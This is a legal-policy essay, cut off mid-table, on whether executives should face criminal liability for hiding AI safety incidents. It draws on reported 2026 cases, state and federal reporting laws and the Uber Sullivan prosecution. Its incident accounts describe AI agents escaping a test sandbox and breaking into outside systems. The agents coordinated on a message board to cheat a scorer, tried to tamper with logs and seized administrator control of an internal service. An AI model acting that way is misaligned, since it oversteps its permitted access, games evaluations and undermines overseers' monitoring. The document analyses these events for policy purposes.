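# Personal criminal liability for executives who conceal AI safety incidents

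## Three kinds of AI incident and who can be punished for hiding them

Personal criminal liability means that prosecutors can charge a named person for wrongdoing inside a company, as well as or instead of the company, and that a conviction can lead to prison. Legislatures have applied it to executives over false accounts, unsafe food and deaths at work. It became a practical question for artificial intelligence in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies are among those that train the most capable AI models, which the laws regulating them call frontier developers. One victim heard from the developer on the day it linked the break-in to its system, while another heard four weeks after the developer had written up the incident. Neither delay amounts to a crime on the evidence so far, but both raise the question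 of what the law could do to an executive who deliberately hid such an incident.

The systems were agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and can run commands and use other software.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards and was running the test in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and searched for the answers to the test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from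 an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Outside investigators checked part of this. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared an improvised message board and cooperated on tricking the test's scorer, including by trying to tamper with logs. The investigators had come to study the agents' behaviour, so the main source for what people at OpenAI knew is OpenAI itself, an interested party whose outside lawyers were closely involved in the response.

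On that account, the company learned of the problem piecemeal. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and recognised that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the same service, and took it offline. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the shorter account that accompanied the technical report. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

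Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and went to law enforcement, still without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. If that detail is right, it is good evidence that the people making contact did not know their own agents were involved. On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's network prompted a new investigation. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely link that day and publicly named itself on 21 July.

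In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Reuters' sources, as reported in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said the company was unaware until Hugging Face's post. The technical report is consistent with both accounts, because OpenAI did notice strange activity on its own network but connected it to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had gone public. The statement of 21 July credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. But it gave no date for OpenAI's discovery, so readers could not tell that the alert which led OpenAI to the link came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

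About a day passed between recognising the incident and disclosing it. The longer delay came earlier, when several groups of employees each had part of the information and nobody with authority put it together. That is a management failure, and it would be very hard to charge anyone with concealment for it.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is more awkward for OpenAI. After July, the company reviewed old training and test runs and found that an agent had broken into a statistics portal on 18 June. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare public health scheme. The agent had been asked to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

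Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. Its email reached Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 84 days after the breach. It was sent to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened it the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, a delay for which the government, not OpenAI, was responsible. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

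The same review had also found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The last notice came about six weeks after the discovery.

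It is unclear who decided to wait. The tabled papers show that the security team knew by 12 August, but not which executives did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had wanted a fuller picture of what had happened before contacting the affected organisations. He added that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026, citing the *Guardian*). That would matter to a prosecutor only if Altman already knew about the breach, and Marles's recollection cannot settle whether he did.

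A more concrete discrepancy concerns credentials. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed any. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), said that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, according to the text reproduced in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The investigation may have learned more in those 18 days, or the email may have been careless. Proving a crime of dishonesty would require showing that whoever wrote or approved the email knew at the time that it was false, and no evidence of that has come out.

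The record supports describing OpenAI's conduct as delay rather than concealment. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, which is evidence against the theory that the company was trying to hide it. This also makes the case important, because the victim may have depended on the developer to learn of the breach. Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He was referring to the company and did not name any individual.

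### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic, its main competitor, to check its own records. Anthropic began reading transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. An alert to clients from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed were affected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that the incidents happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet.

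Three days from discovery to notice is quick, but the intrusions predated the review. Until 23 July, Anthropic had nothing to disclose because it had not looked. A law against hiding incidents would not have applied to that earlier period.

### Stolen weights, dangerous findings, misbehaviour

All of these events were cases of misbehaviour, meaning harmful or deceptive action by an AI model that its developer did not intend. Developers usually call this misalignment. An AI company might also want to hide the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It might also want to hide a dangerous capability finding, a test result showing that a model can give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These categories can overlap. The Hugging Face intrusion was misbehaviour,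 and it also proved that the models could break into a well-defended company.

An invented frontier developer, Calder, will supply an example of each.

In the stolen-weights case, Calder's head of security learns that an outsider has copied the weights of the company's best model. She tells her team to log the theft as a failed intrusion and delete the records of the transfer.

In the virus-test case, Calder's testers report two weeks before a product launch that the new model gives a novice serious help in making a dangerous virus. The head of research launches the model on schedule and signs a public safety report stating that the tests found no such risk.

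In the hospital case, a Calder agent on an internal test run gets into a hospital's booking system and copies staff files. The chief executive reads the internal write-up and decides not to tell anyone, and no one asks about the incident.

The three incidents differ in who else might find out about them. A thief knows the weights were stolen and may sell or publish them. A hospital could find the incident in its own logs, although the Medicare portal's operator had logs too and noticed nothing. The virus test leaves no trace outside Calder, so if it ever becomes public, an employee will probably have disclosed it.

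### The legal terms

Criminal liability means a person can be punished. The state brings the case, has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for imprisonment. Civil liability is mostly about money. A regulator or an injured party sues, usually has to show only that its claim is more likely than not to be true, and can win damages, a penalty or a court order. The hospital could sue Calder for the cost of cleaning up even if no one had committed a crime.

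Under US federal law, a company is also criminally liable for an offence that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But a company cannot go to prison, and its fines ultimately fall on shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Individual liability falls on executives, but employers and insurers often cover their legal fees and civil damages. No one else can serve an executive's prison sentence, which is much of the reason that people who want more disclosure are drawn to criminal law.

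Most serious crimes also require proof of the accused's mental state, which lawyers call mens rea. Intent and knowledge are the most serious mental states, followed by recklessness (seeing a serious risk and running it anyway) and negligence (failing to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). Some US courts have let prosecutors add together what several employees knew in order to convict a company, but to convict an individual, prosecutors have to prove what that person knew. The difference matters in a case like OpenAI's, where one team saw the message board in May, responders saw it again in June, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know of it.

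There must also be a duty to disclose, meaning a legal obligation to tell a named body about an event. People generally don't have to report their own bad news, and silence alone is rarely a crime without such a duty. The duty can come from a statute, a contract, a regulator's question, or an earlier statement that has since become misleading. Some US states now require frontier developers to disclose certain serious incidents. In October, Australia was still considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee they would welcome it.

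Once a duty is involved, it matters a great deal how an executive keeps an event quiet. Calder's chief executive simply says nothing about the hospital, and whether his silence is an offence depends almost entirely on whether some law required him to speak. The head of security conceals the theft by relabelling it and deleting the records, acts meant to keep others from learning of it. Several existing crimes cover such acts in certain settings. The head of research makes a false statement, which can be criminal even where she could lawfully have kept quiet, depending on whom she misleads and what they do in reliance on it. Any of the three incidents could be hidden in any of these ways. A half-truth falls between silence and falsehood, because every word is accurate but the statement leaves out what would change its meaning.

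Real incidents tend to be closer to silence than to concealment. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI agents took over a communally edited German wiki and used it to cheat on tests. OpenAI officials learned of this weeks before it became public and did not disclose it, according to a Reuters report relayed by CTech. Unless OpenAI had a duty to report the incident or acted to mislead, it would be legally wrong to call this silence concealment, whatever one thinks of the conduct. OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Lawyers in the prosecution of Uber's former security chief also fought over the line between silence and concealment.

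### Disclosure to whom

"Disclosure" covers at least four different acts, and a company can perform one while withholding another.

A regulator can compel changes, and a company can often report to one in confidence. Telling a regulator matters most for the virus test, because there is no victim to warn and publishing the details could help someone who wants to cause harm. Telling victims lets them repair the damage. Services Australia, for example, closed its portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Securities law protects investors because they need to know what affects the value of their shares. A theft of Calder's best model would plainly interest them, but a few staff files copied at one hospital might not. Telling the public can lead other companies to discover their own incidents, as Anthropic found its three because OpenAI had announced its own.

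The order of disclosure also matters, because announcing a security flaw before the victim has fixed it invites other attackers. Anthropic was therefore sensible to tell victims on Monday and the public on Thursday, and a law that punished every hour of public silence would wrongly penalize that delay. A reporting duty also has to specify a recipient who reads reports promptly, since the Medicare email reached the right agency but through an inbox that staff checked once a day.

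### The question

Would prosecuting individuals for hiding incidents increase timely and truthful disclosure, compared with penalties on companies alone?

The timeliness of a disclosure should be measured from when a responsible person learns of the incident, which makes the troubling figure for Medicare 29 days, not 84. A disclosure is truthful if it matches what the company knows at the time and the company corrects it if the facts change. Personal criminal liability should be compared with fines and lawsuits against companies, not with having no penalties at all. The number of convictions is a poor measure of success because a law could produce none either because everyone reports or because nobody can prove a case.

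The number of incidents that come to light through developers is roughly the number that happen, multiplied by the share companies find and the share of those they disclose. Threatening executives with prosecution targets the share disclosed, but the share found depends on effort that companies can scale back. Anthropic had to go through more than 141,000 runs to find its three incidents, and OpenAI told the Australians that it was spending over US$500,000 a day on its own search, which had by then led it to notify more than 100 organisations. If a company finds half of its incidents and discloses half of those, outsiders learn of a quarter. If prosecution pushed disclosure up to 90 per cent but frightened managers let the share found drop to 20 per cent, outsiders would learn of fewer incidents than before, only 18 per cent.

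## Which AI incidents companies must report

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a state agency. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union also has a reporting duty, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace the state duties with a federal one. The exact wording of these duties can matter more to a prosecutor than the seriousness of an incident, because silence is rarely a crime without a duty to disclose. Under the state laws as written, a thief could copy a developer's best model without the developer having to report it to any of the three states.

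### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
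3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The same four appear in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

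"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

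The condition that someone be hurt was added late to California's SB 53. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary written around the time of the bill's passage, attributes it to new amendments, and the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes last-minute changes in September 2025 that narrowed the bill. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers a theft of model weights that leads to property damage or loss. A theft that caused only property damage could therefore count as a critical safety incident under the whistleblower provisions even though the company would not have to report it to the state.

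### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
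| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That report goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

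New York's governor signed the final version of RAISE on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It is unclear when the Illinois reporting duty begins. The reporting section has no separate start date, which suggests that it applies as soon as the Act does, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. In September 2026, California passed another AI law, on independent verification organisations, which adds a separate chapter to a different code and leaves SB 53's reporting sections unchanged, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

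The event that starts the clock may matter more than whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours. California's 15 days run from discovering "the critical safety incident", so a company whose managers never decide that an event qualifies can argue that it has not discovered one. New York and Illinois start the clock once the developer has learned enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whatever its managers conclude, which is much harder to evade. However, none of the reporting sections specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 several teams each knew part of what had happened.

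A report under these laws can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, California will publish yearly summaries with the names removed (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

The reporting sections do not require a developer to tell the victim. If the Medicare breach had been a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by about 27 August, because its security team had written it up by 12 August. That deadline would have fallen two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to a California emergency office, which may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies but has no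 duty to warn Services Australia.

The penalties in California and New York apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million, and they are small for companies of that size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of these companies. OpenAI's search of its old records was costing more than $500,000 a day. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither statute sets a penalty for them if they don't.

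Executives do not pay these penalties. The California and New York provisions penalize the large frontier developer, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois penalties as following New York's structure. In New York and Illinois, a frontier developer is a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and "person" includes an individual, so someone who trained one without a company could in theory be liable. But a chief executive employed by the developer is not the developer. New York also lets its AI office act, after a hearing, against "any person" who operates a frontier model without a current registration statement or who submits false information in one. That wording might cover an individual, but the statement contains ownership and contact details, so hiding a break-in would not make it false.

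Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York and Illinois also expressly bar private lawsuits under their Acts. Any pressure on an executive is therefore indirect, through a fine on the employer that the attorney general may choose not to seek.

### The ban on false statements

Each state law also prohibits some false statements. This ban goes further than the reporting duty in one respect, because it applies even if no one has been hurt. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its frontier AI framework, the safety plan that the laws require it to publish. The ban covers statements to the public as well as to regulators, so a blog post could violate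 it.

The attorney general does not have to prove a deliberate lie. The statutes excuse a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still lead to a penalty. "Misleading" also covers at least some half-truths.

The weak point is the subject matter. For example, OpenAI's statement to Services Australia about credentials concerned a break-in at a statistics portal. It would be hard to present that as a statement about a risk to more than 50 lives or a billion dollars of property.

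### Calder's incidents under the state laws

Assume that Calder is a large frontier developer and that all three laws are in force.

In the stolen-weights case, Calder doesn't have to report the theft on the day it happens, because nobody has been injured, the model has not deceived anyone, and no catastrophe has occurred. If someone later uses the stolen copy to kill or injure people, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, and California gives Calder 15 days from discovering this to report it. The duty therefore arises too late for a report to prevent the first injury. It is also less likely to arise because the head of security has deleted the transfer records, which may make it impossible to trace the harm to the theft.

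Calder might still break the law indirectly. Its published framework has to describe how it protects unreleased weights, and California and New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework required Calder to report every theft to the board, concealing this one would violate it. A vaguer framework would give the state less to enforce, so companies have a reason to write vague ones. It is unclear whether the false log entry counts as a "statement about catastrophic risk", because that rule seems to have been written for public claims.

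The virus test is not a critical safety incident under any of the four headings, because it shows what a model could do, while the definition covers harm that has happened and deception by a model. If Calder shelved the model, it might never have to disclose the result to a state. Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use* of their models, but a test of how much a model would help an outside novice does not obviously belong in that summary.

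Launching the model changed Calder's legal position, because a large developer has to publish a transparency report before or at launch, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The report that the head of research signed very probably breaks both the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to publish a compliant report. Only the company could be fined, so the states' laws treat the worst lie in the three examples as a company's civil violation, even though one identifiable person signed it.

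The hospital case is the clearest example of a gap in the reporting duties. No one was injured and the agent did not deceive Calder, so the chief executive can read the write-up and keep it private without breaking any of the three duties. If the intrusion had disrupted appointments and a patient had been harmed as a result, Calder might have had to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

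### Why the Hugging Face breach was arguably not reportable

The Hugging Face intrusion tested the definition within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition element by element and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They discuss all three states' versions of the definition, although only California's law was in force in July.

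They set aside the three categories that require actual harm, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The remaining category, deception by a model, applies only if several conditions are all met.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and that the agents might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

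The condition about evaluations was easier to satisfy because OpenAI had not designed its hacking test to elicit deception or an attack on an outside company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Most improvements in AI models increase risk to some extent, and an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths.

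Later evidence makes the case for reporting stronger than it looked in July. The METR investigation found attempts to tamper with logs, which come close to the ordinary meaning of subverting a developer's monitoring. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both on a much smaller scale. A regulator could reasonably reply that a successful break-in at a well-defended company is good evidence that a larger one has become more likely. The statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a court could accept either argument.

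That ambiguity would be a serious problem for a criminal charge based on the same duty, though it might be tolerable if the only consequence were a modest fine. An executive who took legal advice in July and decided not to report could cite a published analysis by two specialists, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive knew a report was due.

Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition makes the duty to report depend on information that reporting is supposed to produce. Without that information, nobody can often tell whether a model was deceiving its developer or whether the event indicates a wider danger. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, and would extend reporting to events that are unexpected or that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden of reporting, they suggest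 a simple notice during an incident and a fuller report afterwards, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty, companies would have an incentive to skip the assessment unless the law sets a minimum standard for carrying one out.

Even under this proposal, a category as broad as "unexpected" behaviour would be a poor basis for prosecuting individuals, because such behaviour is common in AI testing. The category might still work well for routine confidential reports. The law therefore need not make every failure to report a required event punishable by prison.

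### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models classed as posing "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. These providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, without undue delay, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

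The EU definition is broader than the American one, which matters for the hospital case. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. If the hospital were in Lyon, copying staff files might breach the rules that protect that right, and Calder might have to report it even if no one was hurt. This argument is plausible but far from certain, and it would not apply to a hospital in Ohio.

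A stolen model does not fit the Article 3 definition neatly, but a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 covers such thefts. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Signing is voluntary, and companies use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on the risks of each covered model, so they can confidentially disclose a result like Calder's virus test even though it is not an incident.

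The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. These fines are much larger than those the American states can seek, but they too fall on the company. The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, so it is debatable whether the duty covers an internal research model that the developer never meant to release, such as the one that did most of the damage in July.

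### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named itself as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists five other sponsors from both parties and records no action on the bill beyond referral to two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' four categories of incident but removes the injury condition from two of them. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control, even if no one was injured. They would report incidents confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. They would have to report an imminent risk of death or serious physical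 injury to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

Under this bill, Calder would have to report the theft of its weights within three days, so the head of security's false log entry would conceal something the company had to disclose. The hospital intrusion would probably count as loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. The virus test would still not count as an incident.

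The change could have mattered in July. On 5 July, OpenAI found that the agents had taken over an internal service. If that was a loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. No one can know whether an official who read it would have stopped the tests in time. But preparing the report might have led someone to connect the takeover with the message board that other staff had already seen.

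The bill's civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. It applies to all frontier developers, including those too small for the states to fine. The maximum for a report filed 26 days late would be $26 million, compared with $1 million in California. A daily penalty gives companies a strong reason to report on time, but a weaker reason to report once they have missed the deadline, because the penalty they would face grows each day. If Calder hid a theft for a year and then reported it, the company could face a penalty of more than $350 million, with no reduction for coming forward.

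The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than those in the state laws. It applies only to the transparency report that accompanies a new model, and it prohibits a developer from *knowingly* making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression there. That would cover the head of research's report, and Calder would again face the penalty. Other provisions or the general federal law on false statements would have to cover a lie in an incident report.

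The largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside assessor access to their records. If the assessor determined that information in a developer's follow-up report to the government was no longer accurate, the assessor would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days. This would be a practical check on concealment because the assessor might find an incident that executives had kept quiet. The lead assessor would have to sign a certification that the assessment is accurate and omits nothing material, but no executive of the developer would have to sign anything comparable.

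The bill's only criminal provision covers violations of emergency orders rather than incident reporting. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order, or wilfully directed, induced or procured a violation, could be fined up to $1 million per violation and imprisoned for up to ten years. This would include an executive who told staff to keep a suspended model running.

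The bill sets no criminal penalty for an executive who hides the incident that would have justified the order. The Secretary can act only on a danger that somebody has revealed, so an executive who successfully concealed one would also avoid the only offence that carries prison. Outside assessors must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, which reduces this problem for the largest companies but leaves it in place for every other frontier developer.

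The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws this provision is aimed at. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a state prosecutor could bring an ordinary fraud charge. But a state probably could not make it a crime for an AI executive to withhold an incident report, because the crime would depend on a reporting duty that the state could no longer impose.

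For stolen weights and loss of control, replacing the state duties with the federal one would clearly increase what companies have to disclose. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for receiving reports, while the clause that overrides state law has no delayed start. Unless Congress fixed that, or courts read "new" obligations to exclude those already in force, developers could spend up to six months with no state duties and no system for receiving their federal reports.

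## The Uber case and the line between silence and concealment

The state reporting laws penalize companies, but general federal criminal law can already apply to an executive who hides an incident. The leading example did not involve AI. In October 2022 a federal jury in California convicted Joseph Sullivan, the former chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, of obstructing an investigation and concealing a felony after hackers stole the company's data. *The Fallout From the First Trial of a Corporate Executive* (Dwyer, 2022) described the case as the first criminal prosecution of an executive over the response to a data breach. Sullivan did much more than keep quiet about the breach, and the appeal court left open whether an executive in his position could obstruct an investigation by silence alone.

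### Two breaches and one investigation

In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) set out the facts for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers California. In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then began investigating Uber's data security and the company's statements about it. According to Dwyer, the FTC served a formal demand in 2015 that covered any other unauthorised access to users' personal information.

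Uber hired Sullivan that year. He gave FTC staff a presentation on the company's security, supervised at least two of its official statements to the agency, and testified on 4 November 2016 about how Uber protected its data.

Ten days later, Sullivan received an email from an unknown sender. Hackers had entered Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The FTC was already investigating the same type of breach, and Sullivan's team saw the problem at once. They noted in their shared log that he had just testified on this topic.

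Judge William Orrick, who presided over the trial, described what happened next in a January 2023 order, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to Sullivan's Supreme Court petition. Sullivan told a subordinate, "This can't get out." He asked Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" A bug bounty program pays outside researchers to find and report security flaws. Uber normally paid at most $10,000, but it paid these hackers $100,000.

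In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement. They promised to destroy what they had and tell nobody about the flaws, and they stated that they "did not take or store any data". That statement was false, since they had downloaded a great deal. Clark testified that the wording was Sullivan's idea and that Sullivan said it would stay when Clark pointed out the error.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's private data in cloud storage was encrypted, although the breach had just shown that some of it was not.

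Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in the autumn of 2017. Sullivan told the new chief executive about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data. He also misstated the timing of the payment and left out its amount and the size of the breach. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach publicly. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with more reporting obligations.

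### Obstruction of an agency proceeding

The more serious charge was obstruction under 18 U.S.C. § 1505, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had to prove three things:

1. A proceeding was pending before a federal department or agency.
2. Sullivan was aware of it.
3. He intentionally endeavoured, corruptly, to influence, obstruct or impede it.

The statute defines "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, which includes making a misleading statement and withholding or concealing information. The attempt does not have to succeed. Orrick told the jurors that obstruction had to be a substantial aim of Sullivan's, but not necessarily his main one.

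The first two elements were easy to prove, because Sullivan had testified in the investigation. On the third, Orrick singled out the instruction to fit the breach into the bounty program, the edits to the agreement and the payment. Another Uber lawyer testified that Sullivan had described the payment as essentially a way to avoid embarrassing the company. That testimony could help either side, since wanting to avoid embarrassment is different from wanting to mislead a regulator. Orrick reasoned that jurors could consider it alongside Sullivan's recent testimony and his demands for secrecy, and infer that he wanted to keep the breach from drawing further FTC attention.

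Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, wrote in their March 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court that the government never showed that he lied to the FTC, asked anyone else to lie, or destroyed evidence. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the encryption statements he approved. Still, Dwyer read the prosecution's theory as relying less on any explicit lie than on Sullivan continuing to deal with the FTC without correcting what he and Uber had already told it.

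### Misprision of felony

The second charge was misprision of felony under 18 U.S.C. § 4, which carries up to three years in prison. The crime is old and rarely charged, and it doesn't require an investigation or any statement to the government.

| What prosecutors had to prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|
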